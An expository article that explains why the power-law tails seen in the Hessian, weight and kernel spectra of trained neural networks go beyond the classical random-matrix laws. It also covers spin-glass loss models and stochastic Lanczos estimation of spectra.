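# Power-law tails in the spectra of neural-network matrices, and why classical random matrix laws do not explain them

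## Spectra, tails and power laws

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. Researchers study trained networks partly through matrices, tables of numbers that record how the error curves as the parameters change, how a layer transforms its input, or how similarly the network responds to two examples. The set of a matrix's eigenvalues is called its spectrum. Since about 2018, researchers have reported that the spectra of these matrices follow a power law at large values, meaning that the number of eigenvalues declines slowly, with no natural cutoff. Researchers usually compare these spectra with the classical laws of random matrix theory, the study of the spectra of matrices with random entries. Those laws predict spectra that end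 at a definite value.

An eigenvector of a square matrix A is a nonzero vector v that A only scales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor, so Av = λv. Every matrix whose spectrum we discuss here is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to one another.

### The matrices

Write θ for the list of all P parameters and f(x; θ) for the network's C outputs on an input x (for a classifier, one output per class). The loss is the average error over N examples:

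L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i; θ), y_i)

Here ℓ compares one output with the right answer y_i. It may be the squared difference or, for most classifiers, the cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability.

The Hessian H is the P × P matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to every pair of parameters. Its eigenvalues measure curvature. If θ moves a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the loss changes by a slope term plus ½λt². Along that direction, the loss curves steeply upwards if λ is large, barely curves if λ is near zero, and curves downwards if λ is negative. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

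Because L is a function of the outputs, and the outputs are a function of θ, the chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

H = G + R

G = (1/N) Σ_i J_iᵀ A_i J_i

R = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂f_c) · (∂²f_c/∂θ²), with both derivatives taken at example i

J_i is the C × P matrix of first derivatives of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and A_i is the C × C matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. The Gauss–Newton term G captures the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The residual term R captures that second curvature, weighted by the remaining error. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, writes H for R, while *Depth, Not Data* (2026) calls G the "outer-product Hessian" and R the "functional Hessian".

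For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues. Granziol (2020) notes in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* that the rank of G, the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, cannot exceed N × C. Papyan's test network VGG11, an image classifier, has 28 million parameters, so its G has 28 million eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, at most 500,000 of them, under 2%, can be non-zero.

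R has eigenvalues of both signs, and it vanishes if the network fits every target exactly. Granziol warns against the common mistake of treating zero training error as an exact fit. A classifier can put every training example in the right class while its cross-entropy is still above zero and R is still present. How much of R remains after training depends on the network. *Depth, Not Data* proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, R shrinks exponentially during training in deep linear networks (layers with no non-linear function between them). In Papyan's experiments with VGG11, R was never negligible compared with G.

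A layer's weight matrix W turns the layer's input into its output. Since W is rarely square, researchers study WᵀW. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) forms this matrix for the layers of language models. If v is an eigenvector of WᵀW with length one, its eigenvalue equals the squared length of Wv, so the layer strongly amplifies inputs along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

Kernel matrices compare examples. Let Φ be the matrix of a layer's activations, with one row per example. Entry (i, j) of ΦΦᵀ measures how similarly the layer responds to examples i and j, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the layer's total activity follows one pattern across the examples. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares examples by their gradients instead. It is (1/N)JJᵀ, where J stacks the gradients J_i of all the examples. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error over the training set. Under gradient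 descent with small steps and squared loss, each pattern decays at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, as long as J stays roughly constant.

With squared loss, G = (1/N)JᵀJ, which ties the kernel JJᵀ to the Hessian. If JᵀJv = λv, multiplying both sides by J gives JJᵀ(Jv) = λ(Jv), so JᵀJ and JJᵀ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) use this identity in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* to calculate Hessian eigenvalues from the smaller matrix. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) add in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that R vanishes once the training loss reaches zero, so the full Hessian then shares the kernel's non-zero spectrum too. A power law in one of these matrices therefore implies a power law in the other, and reports of the two are not independent evidence.

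### Density, bulk, outliers and tail

The spectral density p(λ) is the share of a matrix's eigenvalues per unit of λ. For a matrix with n eigenvalues, p(λ) = (1/n) Σ_i δ(λ − λ_i), which places a spike of weight 1/n at each eigenvalue λ_i. In practice, researchers smooth the spikes or count them in bins.

A hypothetical matrix has 1,000 eigenvalues. Of these, 898 lie between 0 and 0.1. Another 99 equal 10/k for k = 1 to 99, so they run 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on down to 0.101. The last three are 40, 60 and 80.

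| Range of λ | Eigenvalues | Width of range | Density p(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 898 | 0.1 | 8.98 |
| above 0.1, up to 1 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| above 1, up to 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.001 |
| above 10, up to 100 | 3 | 90 | 0.00003 |

The 898 small eigenvalues are the bulk. The three largest are outliers, separated from the rest by a gap. The 99 in between are the tail, where eigenvalues grow steadily rarer without leaving a clear gap. From the second row of the table to the third, λ rises tenfold and the density falls a hundredfold, which gives a straight line of slope −2 on a plot with logarithmic axes.

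Real Hessians also have outliers, a tail and a bulk, but the bulk is far larger. Papyan found that VGG11's Hessian had about as many outliers as there were classes. The border between tail and bulk is a convention, and some papers count the tail as the upper part of the bulk.

### Power laws and their two exponents

A density follows a power law if p(λ) = Cλ^(−β) for some constants C and β. Multiplying λ by ten then divides the density by 10^β, whatever the starting value. An exponential density e^(−λ) instead falls by a factor of about 8,000 between λ = 1 and λ = 10, and by a factor of about 10^39 between 10 and 100. Human heights cluster around a typical value, and Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, puts the ratio of the tallest recorded adult to the shortest at 4.8. For the populations of American towns, which roughly follow a power law, he puts the ratio of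 largest to smallest at 150,000 or more.

A power law cannot hold all the way down to zero, because λ^(−β) becomes infinite there. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) therefore defines it above a cutoff, written here as λ_min. In most real data, only the tail above such a cutoff follows a power law. The density exponent β must exceed 1 if the tail has no upper limit.

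Many papers skip the density and plot the eigenvalues in order of size, the largest first. If λ_k is the k-th largest, a power law appears as λ_k ∝ k^(−s), and s is the rank exponent. Counting connects the two. Suppose m eigenvalues lie above the cutoff with density exponent β. Integrating the density from λ upwards gives the fraction of them larger than λ:

fraction above λ = (λ/λ_min)^(−(β−1))

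The integration lowers the exponent by one. Now set λ equal to λ_k. By definition k eigenvalues are at least that large, so

k = m (λ_k/λ_min)^(−(β−1))

Solving for λ_k gives λ_k ∝ k^(−1/(β−1)). Hence s = 1/(β − 1), or

β = 1 + 1/s

*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same relation, β = 1 + 1/s, for the Hessian. The tail of the invented matrix, with λ_k = 10/k, has s = 1 and so β = 2, which agrees with the slope in the table. A rank exponent of 0.96 gives β = 2.04, and one of 0.65 gives β = 2.54. A steeper rank plot therefore means a larger s, a smaller β and a heavier tail. The conversion magnifies errors in s when s is below 1. An uncertainty of 0.05 in s becomes 0.05 in β at s = 1, but 0.12 at s = 0.65.

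The outliers take the first three ranks in the whole invented matrix, so the tail begins at rank 4, and the first few points of the rank plot do not lie on the straight line. Xie and colleagues saw about ten such points at the top of the Hessian spectra they plotted.

Papers use α for different exponents. It is the density exponent in Newman, in Clauset and colleagues, and in studies of weight matrices such as *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019). It is the rank exponent in Paquette and Xiao's *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) and in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022), which fits it to a layer's activations. Hodgkinson and colleagues use α for several quantities, including the exponent of the fraction of eigenvalues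 above λ. Depending on the paper, α = 2 can therefore mean a density exponent β of 2, 1.5 or 3.

*Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Calvo, 2026) uses α differently, for the power that links a layer's curvature along certain directions to the size of the gradient there. That α must be multiplied by γ, the rate at which the gradient's singular values fall with rank, to give a rank exponent. Another exponent, μ, describes a matrix's entries rather than its eigenvalues. By the formula in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), random entries with a tail exponent μ between 2 and 4 give a weight spectrum with β = μ/2 + 1. Everything below uses β or s, whatever letter the original paper used.

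### Why the shape matters

Eigenvalues set the speed of training. Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the remaining distance along each eigenvector by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where λ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If λ exceeds 2/η, the factor is below −1 and the distance grows, so the largest eigenvalue limits the step size. In the invented matrix, the outlier at 80 means η must be below 0.025. With η = 0.02, the distance along the tail's top direction (λ = 10) halves in about three steps. Halving takes about 350 steps at the tail's lower end (λ = 0.1) and about 35,000 deep in the bulk (λ = 0.001).

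A spectrum spread over many scales mixes all these rates, and the loss can then fall as a power of the number of steps instead of exponentially. Hodgkinson and colleagues cite theoretical work that derives such rates from a power law in the spectrum of J near zero. They also describe several theories of neural scaling laws (regular patterns in how test loss falls as models and datasets grow) that assume λ_k ∝ k^(−s). Paquette and Xiao base such laws on the spectrum of the data's covariance matrix. All of these theories take the exponent as an input, so a wrong exponent gives wrong predictions.

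Training stability depends on the largest Hessian eigenvalues. Singh and colleagues describe sharpness falling early in training and then rising until the network reaches the "edge of stability", where the largest eigenvalue sits near 2/η. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimates Hessian spectra for language models of up to 100 billion parameters and proposes watching the spectrum during training for signs of instability or collapse. Sharpness alone may be too coarse for some purposes. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the power-law structure of a language model's Hessian predicts how well the model generalises during training, while conventional sharpness measures become nearly useless.

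The exponent also determines how many directions in parameter space matter. One measure is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals n when n eigenvalues are equal and 1 when a single eigenvalue dwarfs the rest. For 1,000 eigenvalues that follow λ_k ∝ k^(−s) exactly, it is about 250 at s = 0.65, 34 at s = 1 and 2.5 at s = 2. When s > 1, the sum of the eigenvalues converges, and *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) notes that measures of effective dimension then stay of order one however large the matrix grows. When s < 1, they grow with the matrix. Calvo measured participation ratios of 1.0 to 1.8 per layer, but along gradient directions, which need not be the Hessian's eigenvectors.

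Xie and colleagues derive a related result about the stability of the leading eigenvectors. The gap between neighbouring eigenvalues shrinks as k^(−(s+1)), and a standard theorem limits how far a small perturbation can rotate an eigenvector, with a bound proportional to the inverse of that gap. At s = 1 the bound is about 10,000 times looser for the thousandth eigenvector than for the tenth. Eigenvectors far down the tail may therefore change considerably during training, while the top few change little.

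These arguments require a spectrum with a power-law tail, which the standard null models lack. Wigner's semicircle and the Marchenko–Pastur law, the two classical predictions for random matrices, give densities that are exactly zero beyond a finite value. A classical law fitted to the bulk of the invented matrix would end near 0.1. Theorists can add three outliers to such a law by hand, but not 99 eigenvalues that thin out smoothly from 0.1 to 10. Researchers report smooth tails like this for trained networks, beginning with the power-law trend that Papyan found in R.

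## What the classical laws of random matrices predict

Wigner's semicircle law concerns symmetric matrices filled with random numbers. Draw the entries on and above the diagonal of an n × n matrix M independently, each with mean zero and variance σ²/n, and copy them below the diagonal. As n grows, the spectral density of M approaches

p(λ) = √(4σ² − λ²) / (2πσ²) for |λ| ≤ 2σ, and p(λ) = 0 beyond.

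Eugene Wigner proved the first version of the semicircle law in the 1950s, and the matrices it describes are called Wigner matrices. Their entries have variance σ²/n, which keeps the scale of the spectrum fixed as n grows. The squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared entries. There are n² entries with an average square of σ²/n, so this sum is nσ², and the mean squared eigenvalue is σ² for every n.

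The distribution of the entries hardly affects the semicircle. Entries that are +σ/√n or −σ/√n with equal probability give the same semicircle as normally distributed entries, the case physicists call the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble (GOE). If all the entries have the same distribution, a finite variance is enough to produce the semicircle (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2021, *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications*).

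Independence matters far more. Without the division by n, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with 10,000 rows and independent entries of variance 1 is near 2√10,000 = 200, because positive and negative entries mostly cancel. If every entry is 1, the largest eigenvalue is 10,000. Erdős (2010), in *Universality of Wigner random matrices*, uses a similar contrast to explain why independent entries keep the eigenvalues small.

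### Where the edge comes from

The edge at 2σ follows from a quadratic equation. For a complex number z, the matrix (M − zI)⁻¹ is the resolvent of M, and its normalised trace is

m(z) = (1/n) tr (M − zI)⁻¹ = (1/n) Σ_i 1/(λ_i − z)

This function determines the whole spectrum. For z = x + iy with y small and positive, each eigenvalue λ_i adds y/((λ_i − x)² + y²) to the sum for the imaginary part. As a function of x, this term is a bump of width y and area π centred on λ_i. The imaginary part of m(z), divided by π, is therefore the spectral density at x, smoothed over a width y. As y shrinks to zero, it becomes the density itself.

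To find m(z), look at one diagonal entry of the resolvent. Delete row i and column i from M to get a smaller matrix M′, and let v be the deleted column without its diagonal entry. The Schur complement formula, which *An Exposition on Wigner's Semicircular Law* (2019) also uses, gives

[(M − zI)⁻¹]_ii = 1 / (M_ii − z − vᵀ(M′ − zI)⁻¹v)

For large n the denominator simplifies. M_ii has size σ/√n and vanishes. The last term is a sum over pairs v_j v_k, weighted by entries of the smaller resolvent, and v is independent of M′. The pairs with j ≠ k average to zero because the entries are independent and centred. The pairs with j = k average σ²/n each, so together they give σ² times the normalised trace of the smaller resolvent, which is almost exactly m(z). Every diagonal entry is thus close to 1/(−z − σ²m), and so is their average, m itself:

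m = 1/(−z − σ²m), or σ²m² + zm + 1 = 0

The solution that vanishes for large z is

m(z) = (−z + √(z² − 4σ²)) / (2σ²)

When z is real and larger than 2σ, the square root is real, m has no imaginary part, and the density is zero. Between −2σ and 2σ the square root is imaginary, and dividing the imaginary part of m by π gives the semicircle. The edge is the point where the discriminant z² − 4σ² changes sign.

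We assumed equal variances so that every diagonal entry would obey the same equation. Erdős shows that this still works when the variances differ from entry to entry, as long as they have the same sum in every row. If the row sums differ, the single quadratic equation becomes a system of coupled equations, and the density need not be a semicircle.

Just inside the edge, the density falls to zero as the square root of the distance to 2σ. For a finite matrix with Gaussian entries, Ge and colleagues give the fluctuation of the largest eigenvalue as about n^(−2/3), which is about 0.00002 for ten million rows and σ = 1. In a matrix this large, finite size cannot explain a tail that extends well past the edge.

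### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The second law covers matrices of the form (1/N)XXᵀ, where X has P rows and N columns of independent entries with mean zero and variance σ². The Gauss–Newton term has this form for squared loss and a single output, with X = Jᵀ, P parameters and N examples. Let P and N grow together with a fixed ratio q = P/N. The density approaches

p(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πqσ²λ) for λ₋ ≤ λ ≤ λ₊

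with edges λ± = σ²(1 ± √q)². If q > 1, a share 1 − 1/q of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, because the rank cannot exceed N. The edges again come from a quadratic, σ²qzm² + (z − σ²(1 − q))m + 1 = 0, whose discriminant vanishes at λ₋ and λ₊.

If a network has 100 parameters per data point and σ = 1, then √q = 10, so the edges are (1 − 10)² = 81 and (1 + 10)² = 121. With ten million parameters and 100,000 data points, 9.9 million eigenvalues are exactly zero and the other 100,000 lie between 81 and 121. The largest eigenvalue is only about 1.5 times the smallest non-zero one.

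These numbers are easier to understand from the smaller matrix (1/N)XᵀX, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues. Each diagonal entry is the average of one data point's 10 million squared gradients, multiplied by P/N, so it is very close to 100. The off-diagonal entries are small random numbers with standard deviation 10/√N. The matrix is therefore roughly 100 times the identity plus a Wigner matrix with σ = 10, which would put the eigenvalues between 80 and 120. The exact edges are 81 and 121.

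| Parameters per data point (q) | Share of eigenvalues at zero | Range of the others (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 0.81 to 1.21 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.25 to 2.25 |
| 1 | none | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 75% | 1 to 9 |
| 100 | 99% | 81 to 121 |

In the row q = 1, the density near zero is close to 1/(π√λ), which appears as a straight line of slope −1/2 on logarithmic axes. This is a power law, and someone fitting the spectrum could mistake it for a power-law tail, but it describes the smallest eigenvalues, and the density is still zero above 4.

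For G, the independence assumption means that knowing the gradient of one parameter on one example doesn't help predict any other entry of G. Correlations between entries change both the edges and the shape of the spectrum, and some produce power-law tails.

### Adding two random matrices

The Hessian is a sum, G + R, and the eigenvalues of two matrices do not generally determine those of their sum. A law for the spectrum of each part is therefore not enough to give the spectrum of the Hessian. Suppose A and B each have half their eigenvalues equal to +1 and half equal to −1. If they have the same eigenvectors, the eigenvalues of A + B are ±2 when the signs match, and A + B is zero when the signs are opposite.

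In a third case, the eigenvectors of B point in random directions relative to those of A, and the eigenvalues of A + B spread continuously from −2 to 2. For large matrices related this way, the two spectra alone determine the spectrum of the sum, through an operation called free addition.

Setting g = −m(z) and solving the semicircle's quadratic for z gives z = 1/g + σ²g. Subtracting 1/g leaves σ²g, the R-transform of the semicircle (unrelated to the residual term R). Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, state that R-transforms add. Two semicircles with variances σ₁² and σ₂² therefore combine into one with variance σ₁² + σ₂².

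The R-transform of the Marchenko–Pastur law with σ = 1 is 1/(1 − qg). Adding a semicircle of variance s² gives

z = 1/g + s²g + 1/(1 − qg)

which is a cubic equation for g. Take q = 0.25, so that the Marchenko–Pastur part starts at 0.25, and add a semicircle that extends to −0.59. The lower edge of the sum is at 0, whereas simply adding the two edges would give −0.34. The directions in which one matrix is most negative are rarely those in which the other is smallest.

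Free addition of a semicircle and a Marchenko–Pastur law cannot create a tail. The largest eigenvalue of a sum never exceeds the sum of the largest eigenvalues, so the combined spectrum ends at a finite edge.

### Spikes

A few eigenvalues can still escape. Add to a Wigner matrix M a matrix θuuᵀ, where u is a vector of length one and θ is positive. The addition has a single non-zero eigenvalue, θ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove that, for large n, the largest eigenvalue of the sum approaches

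θ + σ²/θ if θ > σ, and 2σ otherwise.

With σ = 1, a spike of strength 0.9 produces no outlier, and the largest eigenvalue stays at 2. A strength of 1.5 moves it to 2.17, and a strength of 10 to 10.1. The threshold follows from the condition for an eigenvalue outside the bulk. A number z outside the spectrum of M is an eigenvalue of M + θuuᵀ exactly when uᵀ(zI − M)⁻¹u = 1/θ. If u points in a random direction, the left side is close to g(z) = −m(z), which decreases as z moves away from the bulk. Its highest value outside the bulk is g(2σ) = 1/σ, at the edge, so the equation has a solution only if 1/θ < 1/σ, that is, θ > σ.

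The same threshold applies to the top eigenvector. Above the threshold, its squared overlap with u is 1 − σ²/θ², or 0.56 at θ = 1.5. Below the threshold, the overlap tends to zero, so the eigenvector carries no information about u.

A Marchenko–Pastur matrix has a spike when the data vary enough more in one direction than in the rest. Ge and colleagues show that if the variance is ℓ in that direction and 1 in all others, the spike appears when ℓ > 1 + √q and sits at ℓ + qℓ/(ℓ − 1). With q = 100 parameters per data point, ℓ must exceed 11. At ℓ = 50 the spike sits at about 152, above the edge at 121. These theorems hold the number of spikes fixed while the matrix grows, so they suit a handful of outliers, such as one per class.

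### From atomic nuclei to neural networks

Wigner wanted to describe the energy levels of heavy nuclei such as uranium. These levels are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Hamiltonian, which nobody could write down for so many interacting particles. He replaced it with a random matrix of the same symmetry and studied only the statistics of its eigenvalues.

Wigner successfully predicted the distribution of gaps between neighbouring energy levels. If levels fell at random, the gap s, measured in units of the average gap, would have density e^(−s), and 9.5% of gaps would be shorter than a tenth of the average. His formula for the density, (π/2)s·e^(−πs²/4), gives 0.8%, because the eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another. According to *Random matrices* (2015), the formula matches measured spacings to within 1%. *Lectures on random matrix theory and symmetric spaces* shows the same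 repulsion in 1,726 nuclear spacings.

*Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) states that the semicircle does not appear in nuclear data, and *Quantum chaotic systems* (2026) explains that the density of energy levels in real systems usually grows as a power or an exponential of the energy. The density depends on the details of the model, unlike the spacings between levels, which depend on little more than the symmetry of the matrix.

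Theorists of neural networks adopted the part of random matrix theory that had failed for nuclei. They had reason to hope it would work, since Wigner had shown that a model with false assumptions can still make accurate predictions. Pennington (2017), in *Understanding and Improving Deep Learning with Random Matrix Theory*, argued that an exact theory of deep learning was likely to be intractable or uninformative. He added that a network's initial weights are random and that training may change them only by a low-rank matrix. If so, the spectra of a trained network's weight matrices should have a classical bulk with a few spikes.

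In *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, Baskerville (2023) found that the spacings between eigenvalues in the Hessians of real networks match random matrix predictions. This match is not evidence that the eigenvalue density follows the semicircle law, because researchers divide out the local density before they compare spacings.

### The loss as a spin glass

The first influential application of the classical laws was to the question of why gradient descent so rarely gets stuck. A critical point, where the gradient is zero, is normally a local minimum if the Hessian there has no negative eigenvalues. If the Hessian has any, the point is a saddle, and the loss can still fall from there.

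Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, studied a network of depth D with rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is a sum over all paths from input to output, and each path contributes an input value times the D weights along it. They assumed that the input on each path is an independent normal variable, although many paths in a real network share an input. They also assumed that every path is active with the same probability, that most weights are redundant, that the rest are spread evenly over the network, and that the weights lie on a sphere.

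Under these assumptions the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet with disordered interactions. At a critical point of a spin glass, the Hessian is a GOE matrix plus a multiple of the identity that depends on the loss. Let u be the loss per unit of network size, measured so that typical points have u near 0 and good ones are negative. In suitable units the semicircle has its centre at −Du and its edges 2√(D(D−1)) to either side. Its lower edge is above zero only if

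u < −2√((D−1)/D)

For D = 3 the threshold is −1.63. Above it, a critical point is almost certainly a saddle with many negative eigenvalues. Below it, the critical points form layers. The lowest layer contains only minima, the next adds saddles with one negative eigenvalue, and so on up to the threshold. Choromanska and colleagues concluded that large networks have many local minima of similar quality, and that bad ones become exponentially rare as the network grows. They thought searching for the global minimum was impractical and likely to lead to overfitting.

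Their experiments supported the conclusion more than they supported the model. They trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units on shrunken images of handwritten digits. The final losses clustered more tightly in larger networks, as in their simulated spin glasses. After they set every eigenvalue smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero, at most about 1% of the Hessian eigenvalues at the solutions were negative. The experiments did not test whether the spectrum was a semicircle. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues later extended the spin-glass calculation beyond rectified linear units in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), and the layers of low critical points remained.

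### A sum of two classical laws

A single semicircle does not account for the split of the Hessian into G and R. For squared loss, Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, modelled G as a Marchenko–Pastur matrix and R as a Wigner matrix, and combined them by free addition. Liao and Mahoney point out in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models* that this requires G and R to be freely independent, and the errors, data features and weights to be independent normal variables with mean zero.

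R weights each example by its error, so the semicircle's variance is proportional to the mean squared error. As the loss falls, the semicircle narrows and the lower edge of the combined spectrum rises. Pennington and Bahri found a critical loss below which all critical points are minima. In units where the semicircle's variance equals the mean squared error, the critical value for q = 0.25 is 0.087. This is the case worked out above, where the lower edge is at zero.

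Just above the critical loss, the share of negative eigenvalues grows as the 3/2 power of the difference between the loss and its critical value. This is because the eigenvalue density rises as the square root of the distance from the edge of the spectrum, and integrating a square root gives a power of 3/2.

The threshold exists only when the network has fewer parameters than data points. When it has more (q > 1), some eigenvalues of G are zero, and any nonzero residual term makes about half of these negative. At 100 parameters per data point, the model predicts that nearly half of all eigenvalues are negative until the error reaches zero.

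Both theories compute the loss at which a sharp lower edge crosses zero, so both depend on the edge being where the classical laws predict. Granziol showed that adding outliers to the GOE is enough to invalidate the spin-glass argument for high-index saddles. The spectra he measured in trained image classifiers matched neither classical law.

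## Computing the spectrum of a matrix with millions of rows

To compare a trained network's Hessian with a classical law, researchers need its spectrum, but the matrix is too large to diagonalise or even store. VGG11 has 28 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 8 × 10^14 entries, which would fill 3 petabytes at four bytes each. Researchers instead estimate the spectral density with stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which multiplies the Hessian by a modest number of vectors. The method is based on an algorithm that Cornelius Lanczos published in 1950. Physicists have estimated spectral densities in similar ways since the 1970s.

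### Multiplying by a matrix without storing it

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move in direction v, and a program can compute it without forming H. It computes the gradient g, takes the dot product gᵀv, and differentiates that single number with respect to the parameters. Barak Pearlmutter published this method in 1994. Each product takes the time of a few gradient computations and needs memory for only a few vectors of length P.

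The second differentiation needs a record of the first, and the usual software for splitting very large models across GPUs throws that record away. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, kept the record by placing whole layers on different GPUs of one server, which leaves most of the GPUs idle at any moment. Granziol and Juarev replaced the second differentiation with a finite difference:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε

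A Hessian-vector product can be computed with two ordinary gradient computations. On a language model with 32 billion parameters, one product took 22 seconds with this method and 90 seconds with HessFormer.

If the step size ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points. If it is too small, the two gradients are almost equal, and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. In Granziol and Juarev's tests on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, the Hessian's outliers stood out clearly only for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, so a poor choice of ε can make a network appear to obey a classical law.

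### The Lanczos recurrence

The Lanczos algorithm starts from a random vector q₁ of length one, sets β₀ to zero, and repeats four operations for j = 1 to m:

1. Compute z = Hq_j.
2. Compute α_j = q_jᵀz.
3. Subtract α_j q_j and β_(j−1) q_(j−1) from z.
4. Set β_j to the length of z, and q_(j+1) to z/β_j.

The third operation makes the new vector perpendicular to the last two. It is already perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Since H is symmetric, q_iᵀ(Hq_j) = (Hq_i)ᵀq_j, and Hq_i is a combination of q_(i−1), q_i and q_(i+1), which are all perpendicular to q_j if i < j − 1. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm therefore needs to store only two vectors.

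The small m × m matrix T has the α_j on its diagonal, the β_j next to the diagonal, and zeros everywhere else. An ordinary computer can diagonalise T quickly even for m = 1,200. The estimated density has a spike at each eigenvalue ϑ_i of T. The spike's weight ω_i is the square of the first component of the corresponding unit eigenvector, and the weights add up to 1.

To see why this works, write u_i for the eigenvectors of H and v for the start vector q₁. The squares (v·u_i)² add up to 1, and for a random v each one averages 1/P. A distribution with weight (v·u_i)² at each eigenvalue λ_i is therefore equal to the spectral density on average. Its k-th moment is

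Σ_i (v·u_i)² λ_i^k = vᵀH^k v

The m nodes and m weights reproduce these moments exactly for every k from 0 to 2m − 1, which gives 2m conditions for 2m unknowns. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) note in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* that no other rule with m nodes can guarantee more exact moments.

In the invented matrix from the first section, the bulk ends at 0.1, the tail at 10, and the outliers are at 40, 60 and 80. Suppose the bulk is spread evenly and the start vector weighs all eigenvectors equally. Two Lanczos steps give one node at 0.10 with weight 0.9974 and another at 67.5 with weight 0.0026. These nodes reproduce the mean, mean square and mean cube of the eigenvalues exactly. The upper node represents 2.6 eigenvalues, close to the three outliers, but the lower node lumps the tail in with the bulk.

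To draw a density, researchers replace each spike with a Gaussian of width σ:

p(λ) ≈ Σ_i ω_i g_σ(λ − ϑ_i)

Papyan chooses σ so that, if the nodes were evenly spaced, each Gaussian would fall to a third of its peak halfway to the next node. He uses 128 steps, which makes σ 0.27% of the distance between the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues use 90 steps and a fixed σ of about 0.003.

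### What the estimate guarantees

Two densities can share many moments and still differ in places. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru, 2021) bounds the error in Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the true and estimated cumulative curves. These curves give the fraction of eigenvalues below each λ. After m steps, the distance is at most about 12/m times the full range of the spectrum, and for a matrix with tens of millions of rows, a single start vector is enough to reach 1%. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) gives the same scaling, about 1/ε matrix-vector products for an accuracy of ε. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) states that 38/ε steps are enough.

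At m = 1,200, Chen and colleagues' bound is 1% of the range, or 0.8 for the invented matrix. An estimate could move all 99 tail eigenvalues to zero and still satisfy the bound, because the area between the true and estimated cumulative curves would be only 0.05. *Randomized matrix-free quadrature* (2022) cautions that the Wasserstein distance may be unsuitable if one region needs much higher precision than the others, as a tail does.

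The weights provide a better check. With the nodes numbered from largest to smallest, the share of eigenvalues above ϑ₃, weighted by the start vector, is between ω₁ + ω₂ and ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃. Multiplying by P converts these shares into ranks. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) extends the check to any value of λ with Gauss–Radau quadrature, which adds a row and a column to T and chooses the new diagonal entry so that λ becomes an eigenvalue of the enlarged matrix. The total weight above λ then gives its lowest possible rank, and adding the weight at λ gives the highest. Repeating this over a grid of values produces an error band around the whole spectrum.

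The band covers the error from stopping after m steps, but not the error from the random start vector. Chen and colleagues accounted for both sources of error in the Hessian of ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They found, with 99% confidence, that roughly 94% to 99% of the Hessian's eigenvalues lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

### How far down m steps reach

Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m Lanczos steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Everything Lanczos extracts from H in m steps is a polynomial in H of degree at most about m. To distinguish a small eigenvalue from zero, such a polynomial must change noticeably between the two while staying between −1 and 1 from 0 to λ₁. The steepest one has a slope of 2m²/λ₁ at zero, so it needs a distance of order λ₁/m² to change noticeably.

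This assumes that zero is at the end of the spectrum, as it is for the Gauss–Newton term G. If the negative eigenvalues are as large and as numerous as the positive ones, zero is in the middle, where the slope cannot exceed m/λ₁, so the limit is only about λ₁/m.

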